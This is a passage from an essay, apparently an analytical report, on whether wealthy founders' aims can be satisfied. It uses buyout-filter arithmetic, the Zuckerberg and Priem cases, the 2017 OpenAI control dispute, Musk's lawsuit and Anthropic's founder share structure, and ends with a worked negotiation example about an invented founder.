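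| Offers so far | Founders who would rarely stop | Other founders | Share who would rarely stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 1 | 90 | 450 | 17% |
| 2 | 81 | 225 | 26% |
| 3 | 73 | 113 | 39% |
| 4 | 66 | 56 | 54% |
| 5 | 59 | 28 | 68% |

Each offer multiplies by 1.8 (0.9/0.5) the odds that a remaining founder is the type who rarely stops, so five offers multiply them by about 19. These founders start out rare and become the majority by the fourth offer. But 41 of the original 100 have sold by the end, and about a third of the founders who remain are ordinary ones who happened to refuse five times.

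The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes one of them.

| Assumption | Share after three offers | Share after five offers |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 39% | 68% |
| Only 1% of founders would rarely stop | 6% | 16% |
| Other founders refuse 70% of offers | 19% | 28% |
| Another 20% of founders refuse 90% of offers because they love the work | 24% | 30% |

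The last row counts most against the idea that the sale filter leaves mainly people with boundless aims. A founder who loves running the company may have an aim that a finite amount would satisfy, but refuses offers just as often as a founder with boundless aims. After five offers, twice as many founders who love the work remain as founders who would rarely stop.

Earlier filters may also favour cooperative people. About 59% of the investments in the survey came to the firms through professional contacts, other investors or companies they had already funded, and only 10% came from founders who approached them directly. Firms called ten references on average before investing. Someone known for taking more than their share might therefore struggle to get funded. If such a reputation halved the chance of funding for founders who would rarely stop, they would make up about 5% of funded founders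 instead of 10%. But after five offers, with the original refusal rates, they would still be 51% of those who remain, because halving their chance of funding cancels the effect of only slightly more than one offer.

A founder can also be cooperative without ever feeling they have enough. They may treat investors and staff well for decades in pursuit of a goal with no end.

### Yahoo's billion dollars

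In the best-known refusal, Mark Zuckerberg turned down Yahoo's $1 billion offer for Facebook in 2006. The company was about two years old and had 10 million users, according to CNN's *Mark Zuckerberg reveals 'painful' turning point in Facebook's history* (2016). Zuckerberg was 22 and owned about a quarter of the company, so he would have received roughly $250 million.

Mark Zuckerberg's investors disagreed about whether he should accept the offer. Accel Partners, the lead investor, told him to accept, while the investor Marc Andreessen urged him to refuse, according to Business Insider's *The life-changing moment that bonded Mark Zuckerberg with one of his investors*. Peter Thiel, who sat on the board, recalled in Atlanta Black Star that he also leaned towards taking the money. Thiel now treats the refusal as proof of what founders are worth. In remarks reported by Benzinga, he says a professional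 chief executive would have decided to "take the money and run".

Thiel says Zuckerberg opened the board meeting by calling it a formality, since Facebook was obviously not going to sell. In other accounts, Zuckerberg sounds much less certain. Dan Rosensweig, Yahoo's chief operating officer at the time, describes him in Stanford eCorner's *Facebook Refused to Sell* (2010) as a reluctant seller under pressure from his board, and agrees with an interviewer that he signed a letter to sell. Levy, in *Mark Zuckerberg once said yes to selling Facebook. This is what followed*, also writes that Zuckerberg tentatively accepted. After Yahoo's share price fell about 20% during the talks, its chief executive, Terry Semel, reopened negotiations on terms that would have brought the price below $1 billion. Zuckerberg used this as a reason to back out.

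If Semel had closed the deal quickly, Zuckerberg might now be an example of a founder who sold. Rosensweig adds that eBay, AOL, Intuit and Yahoo itself all came close to selling early on. Whether a founder sells can therefore depend on a buyer's mistake as well as on the founder's character.

Zuckerberg's own explanation for not selling Facebook also sounds more like love of the work than boundless desire. By Thiel's account, he told the board that he didn't know what he would do with the money, and that he would just start another social network when "I kind of like the one I already have". In *Mark Zuckerberg*, a 2024 podcast interview, Patel asked whether he had worked out what Facebook was really worth. Zuckerberg said he had lacked the financial knowledge to do that, and repeated that he would just have built another company like it. His answer also suggests that founders who sell don't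 necessarily stop, since he expected to start again.

Zuckerberg may instead have refused Yahoo's offer because he correctly thought the price was too low. Thiel remembers him arguing that Yahoo did not properly value products that did not exist yet. Yahoo's team kept modelling Facebook as a service for 18 million users, roughly the number of American college students, while Zuckerberg insisted that colleges were only where it had started. A founder who expects a company to be worth ten times the offer can refuse without any unusual appetite for money or risk.

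To see how much the forecast matters, suppose that refusing $250 million would leave Zuckerberg with a stake worth $2.5 billion if the company succeeded and $10 million if it failed. With γ = 0, he should refuse if he thinks the chance of success is above about 10%, but with γ = 1 he should refuse only if he thinks it is above 58%. An observer who sees only the refusal can't tell a risk-neutral founder who thinks the chance is 15% from a more cautious one who thinks it is 60%.

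A much higher offer would have been more informative. If Yahoo had offered $10 billion, Zuckerberg's quarter would have been worth $2.5 billion, the most he could have made by refusing in this example, so both the gambler and the cautious founder should have sold. Someone who refuses a price well above their own estimate of the company's value must want something besides the money, or need more money than the offer would provide for a particular goal.

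Zuckerberg also had the power to refuse Yahoo's offer. Years later he told employees that without voting control he would have been fired several times, and gave the Yahoo decision as an example, according to City A.M.'s *Mark Zuckerberg says control over Facebook prevented him being fired*. He lost his whole management team within a year of refusing. A founder who wanted to keep the company as much as he did, but had given up control earlier, might have lost it.

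### The Nvidia founder who sold

Curtis Priem founded the chip company Nvidia in 1993 with Jensen Huang and Chris Malachowsky. When Nvidia listed in 1999 at a value of about $1.1 billion, he owned 12.8%, worth roughly $140 million. By 2006 he had given about two-thirds of his shares to his foundation and sold the rest, according to Phillips (2026), in *Jensen Huang's Co-Founder Curtis Priem Gave Away or Sold Every Nvidia Share*. If he had kept them, he would have had what he called an "excessive amount of money".

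Fore, in *While Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang enjoys an over $120 billion net worth*, calculates that Priem's stake would now be worth more than $450 billion, enough to make him the second-richest person in the world. That figure ignores the new shares Nvidia has issued since, and Phillips puts the value at just over $200 billion. Forbes estimated Priem's actual wealth in 2023 at about $30 million. He owns a private jet and an expensive house, and has given more than $275 million to his old university. He expresses only mild regret, saying he wishes he had kept "a little bit more".

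Priem is a nearly pure example of a founder whose aim could be satisfied, and almost nobody would find him by studying billionaires. His story also limits how much luck can explain, because all three founders had the luck of starting Nvidia. Huang is worth about $125 billion and Malachowsky is also a billionaire, so much of the difference between their fortunes and Priem's comes from what each did with his shares. But a founder who kept the shares out of inertia would have become as rich as one who always wanted more.

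Priem's case is also weak evidence against the objection that people at the top want more because wealth changed them, rather than because earlier filters selected people who already wanted more. He was worth well over $100 million on paper and still decided he had enough. But he is only one person, and the surveys of millionaires left open whether people's targets rise with their wealth.

Founders who accept a buyout could help show whether the very rich keep accumulating because of selection or because wealth changes people. If the cause is mostly selection, founders who sell for $250 million should be more easily satisfied than those who refuse the same sum, and should stay that way. If wealth changes people, those who sold should start wanting billions within a few years too. A study could test this by following both groups from the day of the offer, as long as it recorded which founders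 sold to start something bigger. Both explanations could be true, since founders who pass every filter also spend the most years being rich.

### How much extreme success reveals about drive

Some filters select founders for their results and only indirectly for their personality. A company can succeed in a market by selling good products, whatever its founder wants. How much such a filter changes the typical drive of the founders who remain depends on how closely drive is related to success.

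Both are measured in standard deviations from the average and are assumed to follow a bell curve. Their correlation is assumed to be 0.2, in line with the weak correlations found in studies of founders' traits. The calculation has three steps.

1. The most successful one in 10,000 people are those at least 3.72 standard deviations above the average.
2. The average success of this group is the height of the bell curve at that point divided by the fraction of people beyond it, or 0.000396/0.0001 = 3.96 standard deviations.
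3. Each standard deviation of success goes with 0.2 standard deviations of drive on average, so the group's average drive is 0.2 × 3.96, or about 0.8 standard deviations above normal.

Drive would still vary almost as much within this group as in the whole population, with a spread of about 0.98 standard deviations, because a correlation of 0.2 leaves 96% of the variation in drive unexplained (1 − 0.2²). Roughly 21% of these extremely successful people would have less drive than the average person. But the most driven tenth of the population would make up about 31% of the group, a large change comparable to the effect of two or three buyout offers in the earlier example.

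A stricter filter raises average drive only a little, from 0.8 standard deviations above normal among the top one in 10,000 to 1.0 among the top one in a million. The correlation matters more, and the larger the role of luck, the lower it is. More than half of the firms that Gompers and colleagues surveyed named luck as a contributor to their successes, although 96% named the team. If luck is so important that the correlation is only 0.1, the average drive of the top one in 10,000 falls to 0.4 standard deviations above normal.

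Extreme wealth is therefore weak evidence about a person's drive, even if the very rich as a group are more driven than other people. It is even weaker evidence about whether that person could ever have enough, which is a separate matter from drive.

### Which investors end up with the wealth

Markets also filter people, because those who invest well own more later. In 1992 Blume and Easley asked which traders would end up with the most wealth. In their model, traders repeatedly save part of their wealth and divide the savings among securities that each pay out only if one particular outcome occurs. Each trader follows one rule for how much to save and another for how to divide the savings.

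A mathematical proof shows that if one trader's rules give a higher expected growth rate of wealth share than anyone else's, that trader eventually owns everything. A trader can achieve this by saving at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and dividing the savings among the possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. Someone with γ = 1, accurate beliefs and enough patience would behave this way. The winner is therefore not the person with γ = 0, who counts every dollar the same.

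To see why, suppose people can repeatedly bet any part of their wealth at even odds with a 60% chance of winning. The odds here are fixed, whereas in the model the traders' choices set the prices. A person with γ = 0 bets everything each time, one with γ = 1 bets 20%, and one with γ = 2 bets about 10%. After 100 rounds, the person with γ = 0 has almost certainly lost everything, while the typical person with γ = 1 has 7.5 times their original wealth and the typical person with γ = 2 has about 4.5 times.

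The result requires securities for every possible outcome and a very long time. Blume and Easley also describe later work in which traders choose their saving and investments to maximise expected utility. If they can trade on every outcome and total resources are limited, survival depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk. When some risks can't be traded, optimists can push asset prices so high that investors with accurate beliefs prefer to spend more now, and their wealth eventually disappears. Founders face many risks they can't trade away, so an overconfident founder may sometimes outlast a realistic one.

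Rich lists also record what happens over decades, not over an endless series of bets. If 1,000 people with γ = 0 and 1,000 with γ = 1 make the same favourable bet ten times, about six of the first group will still have any money, but each of them will have 1,024 times what they started with. The luckiest possible person in the second group will have 6.2 times, so the six gamblers would take the top places on a rich list. If those six kept betting, they would probably be ruined too after ten more rounds, but new founders could already have taken their places.

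## The leaders of frontier AI companies

The leaders of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models of their time, were not all selected in the same way. Some founded a company and kept control of it, one sold his company early, and others joined as employees. Their emails, testimony and financial choices are better evidence of what they want than their wealth is. The fullest record comes from OpenAI in 2017, when four of its founders argued over who should own and control a company they thought might change the world.

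### The money OpenAI needed and the control Musk wanted

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its goal was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities at a very wide range of tasks, to benefit everyone. Elon Musk was its largest donor. Before the launch, he wrote to Sam Altman, now the chief executive, that an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit would probably work better. OpenAI (2024) published that email and many others in response to Musk's lawsuit. The emails were written at the time of the events, but OpenAI chose which ones to publish.

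By the summer of 2017 the laboratory was short of computing power. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led the research, wanted to go from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. He estimated that the equipment would cost up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run it for a year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build AGI.

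Musk agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. When he read about the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, he called it "maybe another reason to change course". In August an OpenAI program beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk said it was time for the next step.

The founders spent the next six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, and Sutskever proposed giving Musk a bare majority of the shares and taking 11% each, according to Local News Matters. Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between, reported that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60%. By OpenAI's account, he said he wanted the money for his city on Mars. He also wanted to be chief executive and to appoint four directors, with the other founders filling three seats.

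OpenAI says that Musk demanded absolute control, but he wrote in an email of September 13 that he would "unequivocally have initial control" and that this would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He asked for about the same share of the votes at Tesla in 2024.

However, Musk proposed in the same email that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could have kept a newcomer out. With four appointees on a board of seven, he could have kept his majority for as long as he liked, whatever he intended when he wrote the email.

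### Why the co-founders refused

On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They still wanted to work with Musk, and offered to give up their equity and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire. But they would not accept a structure that could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want such control, and that he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. They feared he would keep his power once the company came close to AGI.

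Sutskever and Brockman also questioned Altman's motives in the email. They wrote that they could not fully trust his judgment because they did not understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term for the quantity a system is trained to minimise. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it fitted with his political goals. They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions, and said they had not pressed Musk on control because their own equity seemed good enough.

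Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He said he would give no more money until they committed to staying, because otherwise he was "a fool" funding somebody else's startup. Altman told the group that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, but he did not answer the questions about his motives.

Musk then proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, where he said it would have a billion-dollar budget right away. The others refused, and he left in February 2018. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and says he has declined several offers of equity in it. If so, he wanted control more than equity alone, although accepting shares would also have made it harder for him to object to the new structure.

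Other evidence suggests Musk was less attached to his position. In OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman's notes from November 2017 describe Musk as willing to reduce his title if the others could raise the money elsewhere. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman recalls Musk saying "maybe I should pass it to my children", but also saying he had not thought about it much. Such an offhand remark is weak evidence that he wanted OpenAI for his heirs.

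### Brockman's billion dollars

Musk's lawyers obtained hundreds of pages of Brockman's private journal. Its best-known line is "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

Reports disagree about when Brockman wrote the entry. Local News Matters places it among entries from August 2017. Fortune (2026) dates it to September, citing Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's order sending the case to trial. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) puts it just days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and Fortune describes a November meeting at which Brockman and Altman gave such an assurance. *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* (Cohen) mentions separate entries from August, September and November.

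September is the best-supported date because it comes from the judge's order. It also fits the neighbouring sentences quoted by Tom's Hardware, in which Brockman asks whether Musk is the "glorious leader" he would pick. That was a natural question while Musk was negotiating to lead the company. The date matters because in early September all the founders were openly planning a for-profit company, and most people in that position would wonder what they might earn. The line would look much worse if Brockman had written it just after promising Musk that there would be no such company.

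Brockman's notes from November 6 are more damaging. He wrote that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. He also wrote that if they said they were committed to the nonprofit and became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI replies that Musk's lawyers quoted the notes selectively. It says that Brockman was working out what he could honestly promise, and that he never agreed to the commitment Musk wanted.

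In May 2026 Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to Newsday (2026). That is about 3.5% of a company valued at $852 billion. Forbes later estimated his fortune at $25.5 billion, more than Altman's (Park (2026), in *Chi è Greg Brockman*).

Brockman said $1 billion would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he had not given the other $29 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). Brockman conceded that he had not, but pointed out that the nonprofit had its own stake, worth as much as $200 billion. He also said compensation was "certainly secondary to the mission" (gentic.news, 2026). In an earlier deposition, he had called becoming a billionaire a secondary motivation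 that "definitely mattered" to him (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition*, 2026).

Molo's question is a reasonable test of whether a person has enough. For a founder who starts with $10 million and has γ = 2, reaching $1 billion provides 99% of the utility they would gain by reaching $30 billion, so they could give away the other $29 billion and lose only about 1% of that gain. With γ = 1, reaching $1 billion provides only 58% of the gain.

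But the test does not settle what Brockman wants. A sum that makes years of work worthwhile is a minimum, and he never said he would want nothing beyond it. He may also have kept his shares because they were hard to sell, for tax reasons, or because he had not decided what to do with them. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, and what he does with his afterwards will be better evidence.

### Musk's case and the verdict

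Musk accused Altman and Brockman of persuading him to fund a charity and then turning it into a business that made insiders rich. He wanted the court to remove both men from OpenAI's leadership, award billions in damages and undo the conversion. Donors usually have no legal remedy if they dislike how a charity later spends their money, as the law professor Sam Brunson told Fortune. The exception is fraud, but it requires proof that someone lied to the donor at the time of the gift, which is why Brockman's journal was so important to the case.

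OpenAI answered that Musk himself had supported a for-profit company, left when he could not control it, and sued to hold back a competitor of his company, xAI.

In May 2026 a jury of nine took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios (2026), *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity, or why Musk had wanted to control it. In a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk responded that the judge had handed out "a free license to loot charities".

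### Comparing the leaders

Altman has no equity in OpenAI. He told Vanity Fair that the company would put its mission before its share price, and that if the price drops, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*).

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. He has said that Google's computing power would speed up the research. DeepMind later spent years asking Google for more independence, without success.

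Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. He has told Chinese journalists that DeepSeek prioritizes research over quick profit.

The table lists these leaders alongside Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's seven co-founders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Musk's figures are for SpaceX, which owns xAI.

| Leader | Stake | Votes | Stated aim | What they gave up |
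|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | None | No majority; a nonprofit controls the company | AGI that benefits everyone | A founder's usual equity |
| Brockman (OpenAI) | About 3.5%, worth nearly $30 billion | No majority | The same mission, with pay secondary | Offered to give up equity in 2017 to keep working with Musk |
| Musk (SpaceX) | About 42% before the listing | 82.4% | A city on Mars; no AI dictatorship by a rival | Declined equity in OpenAI, by its account |
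| Zuckerberg (Meta) | About 13% | About 61% | Personal AI for everyone | About $250 million from Yahoo in 2006; all but $1 of his salary |
| Amodei and six co-founders (Anthropic) | About 1.4% each | 50.1% as a group after the planned listing | Responsible AI for humanity's long-term benefit | Pledged 80% of their equity |
| Hassabis (DeepMind) | Sold his founder's stake in 2014 | No controlling vote | Scientific discovery through AI | His company's independence |
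| Liang (DeepSeek) | About 84%, by reports from early 2025 | Control | Basic research towards AGI | Revenue from models that anyone can download free |

Altman's lack of equity is good evidence that he does not run OpenAI mainly to get richer, though he was already wealthy from other investments. It is not evidence against him wanting control, status or a mission. He clearly wanted the job, since he returned to it days after the board fired him in 2023, but it is still fair to ask, as his co-founders did in 2017, why the CEO title mattered so much to him.

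Zuckerberg and Musk have given up the least control. Musk says he fears what others would do with AI, and Zuckerberg says that without his voting control he would have lost his job before his plans succeeded. Both explanations could be sincere, but people who simply liked being in charge could also give them.

### Anthropic's founders pledge their money and keep their votes

In its filing to go public in October 2026, Anthropic separates financial ownership from control more sharply than any of the companies described so far. The filing creates five classes of shares, named A, E, F, N and T. The public can buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google hold most of the Class N shares, which carry a claim on the company's value but generally no votes.

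A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold the single Class F share. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no claim on Anthropic's value, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Issuing more shares cannot dilute this voting power. If the founders cannot reach a majority on how to vote, the share's votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share ceases to exist if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

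Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Each stake was worth roughly $14 billion at the price investors paid in the company's last private funding round, and would be worth about $28 billion if the company listed at $2 trillion, as some on Wall Street expect (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*).

If the founders keep their pledges, which they can revoke, each will have between $3 billion and $6 billion left. The seven would together own about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the votes. With dual-class shares like Zuckerberg's, a founder who owned 2% would need about 49 votes per share to have the same voting power.

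Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares, worth about $270 million at the private price, into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity until the donor recommends a grant. He no longer owns these shares but still votes them. They are about 2% of the shares listed under his name, so he has yet to give most of what he has pledged.

The arrangement suggests that the founders care more about deciding what Anthropic does than about getting richer. Musk's pay award at Tesla does not show which of these aims mattered more to him. But Anthropic's founders may want control for its own sake or to serve a mission. Anthropic presents its structure as a way to keep the company committed to safe and responsible development, but founders who simply wanted to stay in charge would also have good reason to choose it.

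The limits Anthropic's founders accepted help to tell these apart. The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, so the founders cannot choose most of the directors. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. No single founder controls the Class F share, whereas Musk alone can outvote all the other shareholders at SpaceX.

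These limits are weaker than they first appear. The founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The trust also has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The founders' majority has no fixed end date, and they can confidentially name a ranked list of successors (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). Ben Mann has been at Anthropic since the beginning, and the company still calls him a co-founder, but he has no say over the share.

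Investors may accept such terms because companies with them have done well. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This does not prove that founder control helps, since founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand extra votes.

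A pledge to give money away also does not show that a founder would be cautious. Like the donors discussed earlier, a founder has reason to take more risk with pledged money than with money for personal use if other people give much more to the same causes.

### Filters that are special to AI

People who start AI companies usually already believe that AI will matter enormously. Sutskever thought in 2017 that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" in as little as four years. He and Brockman wrote that if they succeeded, the argument over control would turn out to be the highest-stakes conversation the world had ever seen. Someone who thought AI was an ordinary technology would have had little reason to join that argument.

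This belief makes winning seem more valuable and letting the wrong person win seem more dangerous. Musk feared that Hassabis might create an AI dictatorship, and Sutskever and Brockman came to fear the same of Musk. Each of them could refuse to step aside without an endless desire for wealth or power. A person whose only aim was to prevent a catastrophe might fight for control until someone made AI safe, and then be completely satisfied.

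The belief that AI will be decisive can also keep people out, because someone who thinks it will be very dangerous too may refuse to build it. Those who go ahead tend to think they can do it more safely than their rivals, or that rivals will build it anyway. The filter therefore probably selects more strongly for confidence in one's own judgment than for aims that are never satisfied. People also do not always act on the belief. Brockman wondered in his notes why Musk would not risk his own money or give up on Mars if he really thought AGI would arrive first and change everything.

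The need for capital is a more severe filter. When Brockman and Sutskever said they would eventually need $10 billion, Musk told them donors would "run to the hills". *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic now has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. That is about 42 times what Sutskever expected the hardware for AGI to cost. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

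At these prices, a founder can't keep a small, careful laboratory at the frontier on donations. Those who remain must raise huge sums and tolerate the investors who provide them. This favours people who think on a very large scale, but forces most of them to accept a small share of their own company. A founder who insisted on keeping 50% of the equity could hardly have financed Anthropic. Liang is a partial exception, because his hedge fund could pay for DeepSeek's early work.

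Resignations by worried staff are another filter. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. If people like Coxon leave more often than others, companies will have fewer employees who object to moving fast, and fewer of them to promote.

Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are very worried, and 20% of them leave each year, compared with 10% of the rest. After three years, 154 of the worried employees and 510 of the others remain, so the worried share has fallen from 30% to 23%. New hires could raise or lower that share. The loss is modest, but it would matter more if those who left included the few people senior enough to restrain the chief executive.

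Worried people who leave can also end up in charge of another company. Anthropic's seven founders all left OpenAI, and their company now competes with it. Others stay and seek outside help. Mann, for example, signed a letter in July 2026 from AI employees to the US government about the pace of frontier development.

### Leaders who were hired or sold early

Some leaders of frontier AI companies sold their companies early or joined as employees. Such leaders should be rare if AI companies needed people whose aims are never satisfied. DeepMind stayed at the frontier after Hassabis sold it, and hired executives have led its parent company for years. Sundar Pichai joined Google as an employee in 2004 and became its chief executive in 2015.

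Hassabis kept working on the same problem for years after he sold his company, so he was apparently not after the money. He gave up control to get computing power, whereas Musk left OpenAI when he could not get control. For a founder whose mission needs vast resources, selling may be the ambitious choice. The sale filter, which treats founders who accept a buyout as having had enough, therefore cannot separate founders who want no more from those who want more of something other than money or votes.

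Hired leaders are selected differently from founders. They have to impress the people who promote them, and a board can usually dismiss them, so they have less freedom to pursue private aims. They may still compete as hard as founders because their jobs and bonuses depend on it. Google's hired executives have spent enormous sums on AI, which suggests that competition between companies can produce much of the behavior people attribute to founders' ambition.

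### How far a leader's aims decide what a company does

OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, but he returned within days, after a new board replaced the old one (Fortune, 2025). Nearly all employees had threatened to leave if he did not return. A board's legal power to remove a leader may therefore have little effect if staff and investors want the leader to stay. That support might disappear if a leader tried to slow the company down, since many employees and investors own shares that would lose value.

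Commercial pressure can also pull a company away from its leader's stated priorities. In September 2026 Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026)). By December Brockman had written a memo making "time-discounted revenue", which counts money more the sooner it arrives, the company's "north star" ahead of the planned listing (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). The two positions can be reconciled because revenue pays for safety research as well as new models, but a company that measures its success by early revenue will find it harder to delay a product. ABC News expects pressure for profits to test Anthropic's commitments too once its shares are on the market (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*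 (2026)).

Competition limits leaders even where shareholders do not. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who testified for Musk, said that the first companies to build AGI might control most of the world's economic activity, and that "each company feels that it needs to be in this race". Under cross-examination, he agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla was developing AGI. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making clear that the company will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI.

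One cautious leader might achieve little by trying to slow AI development. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance that the board and investors allow a chief executive to slow down. If they do, rivals make up 80% of the lost progress by hiring the company's staff and winning its customers. On average, the decision has 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, of the effect the leader hoped for. Slowing down is probably harder than speeding up in reality too, since a leader who wants to go faster needs much less permission.

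Governments can override leaders or change what those leaders want to do. China's plan for AI gave Musk another reason to reconsider OpenAI's structure in 2017. Brockman then sketched a path for OpenAI to become a for-profit company in 2018 and a government project at a later date, which he marked with question marks. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's main problem was American restrictions on exporting advanced chips, rather than money, and personal ambition could not remove those restrictions.

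How much a leader's aims matter therefore depends partly on who can stop that leader. Musk and Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders, so their aims probably shape SpaceX and Meta more than Altman's shape OpenAI. Liang has similar power inside DeepSeek but also answers to the Chinese government. At Anthropic, several founders and a board they do not fully choose would have to agree.

A leader's aims may matter most when a government or a rival proposes an agreement to slow down or to share the gains from AI. Competition explains why a company would not slow down alone, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse terms that also bind its competitors. A founder with a majority of the votes could accept or reject such terms even if all the other shareholders disagreed.

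## Judging whether one person would accept a guaranteed share

Anyone negotiating with a leader who can accept or reject terms without others' approval needs to predict which terms that leader would accept. They can make good use of the evidence in five steps.

1. Name the aim. Write down what the next billion dollars would be for, such as heirs, rank, control, a project or a cause. Ignore any aim that would be satisfied even if the person gambled and lost.
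2. Look for a stopping point. Ask what amount would be enough, and whether the person has ever named one and kept to it.
3. Ask whether the person must be the one to achieve the aim, or would be just as happy if somebody else did.
4. List what the person has refused or given up. A choice is strong evidence if it would be much more likely under one aim than under the others.
5. Match an offer to the aim. The right offer may consist of votes, a title or a rule that binds competitors, with money playing a small part.

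### An invented founder with $20 billion

Suppose Ruth founded a company that makes brain scanners. Her 11% stake is worth $20 billion, and its ten-vote shares give her 55% of the votes. She says her mission is to map the entire human brain, which she expects to cost $60 billion. Her company and its rivals can share a new market or fight over it. Sharing guarantees Ruth $100 billion. Fighting gives her a 10% chance of $2 trillion and otherwise leaves her with $5 billion.

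Fighting is worth about $205 billion on average, twice the sure offer. To justify fighting, Ruth would need a 4.8% chance of winning if γ = 0, 50% if γ = 1 and 95% if γ = 2, using the same method as for the $10 billion choice earlier. So she should fight if she values every dollar equally, and share if she is even moderately cautious. Nobody knows her γ, but her record offers some evidence about it.

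Ruth has put $50 million in trust for each of her two children and shows no sign of wanting to leave them more. She has given $3 billion to university laboratories, one of which may finish the map before she does. She also insisted that her company raise money by selling non-voting shares, which protected her majority.

That leaves control and the mission as the most likely aims. An observer might start by thinking them equally likely, and guess that 40% of founders devoted to such a map would fund a competing laboratory, compared with 10% of founders who mainly want control. The gift would then multiply the odds in favour of the mission by four, raising its probability from 50% to 80%. If founders who want control are twice as likely to insist on non-voting shares, that choice halves the odds and lowers the probability to 67%.

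The observer doesn't have to settle the matter, because one offer can serve both aims. Ruth could get the $100 billion, which is enough to pay for the map, and keep her 55% of the votes. The offer would have to change if the evidence were different.

| What Ruth does | Likely aim | Would she take the sure $100 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains her children to run the company | Heirs | Yes, if the family keeps the company |
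| Asks first what her rivals will get | Rank | Only if no rival gets more |
| Gives up money to keep her votes | Control of the company | Yes, if her majority is safe |
| Demands a say over rivals' scanners | Control of the industry | Only if the deal also binds her rivals |
| Pays for the map whoever makes it | A mission with a fixed cost | Yes |
| Tries to stop others from finishing it | A mission she must lead | Only if she leads the project |
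| Wants as much brain research as possible | A mission with no end | Probably not, unless the sure sum rises to about $205 billion |

The last row assumes that each extra dollar of research is as useful as the one before. If good projects would become scarce as funding grows, Ruth should accept a smaller guaranteed share.

Negotiators can also learn about someone's aims by raising an offer in steps, since people who are easy to satisfy should accept early. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes how Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Hitler in the 1930s, until Britain concluded that it was unwilling to give him what he wanted. The method is risky if each concession makes the other side stronger, as Germany's gains in Czechoslovakia did. It can also mislead, because someone who expects a better offer later has reason to refuse one that would satisfy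 them.

### Mistakes in judging a founder

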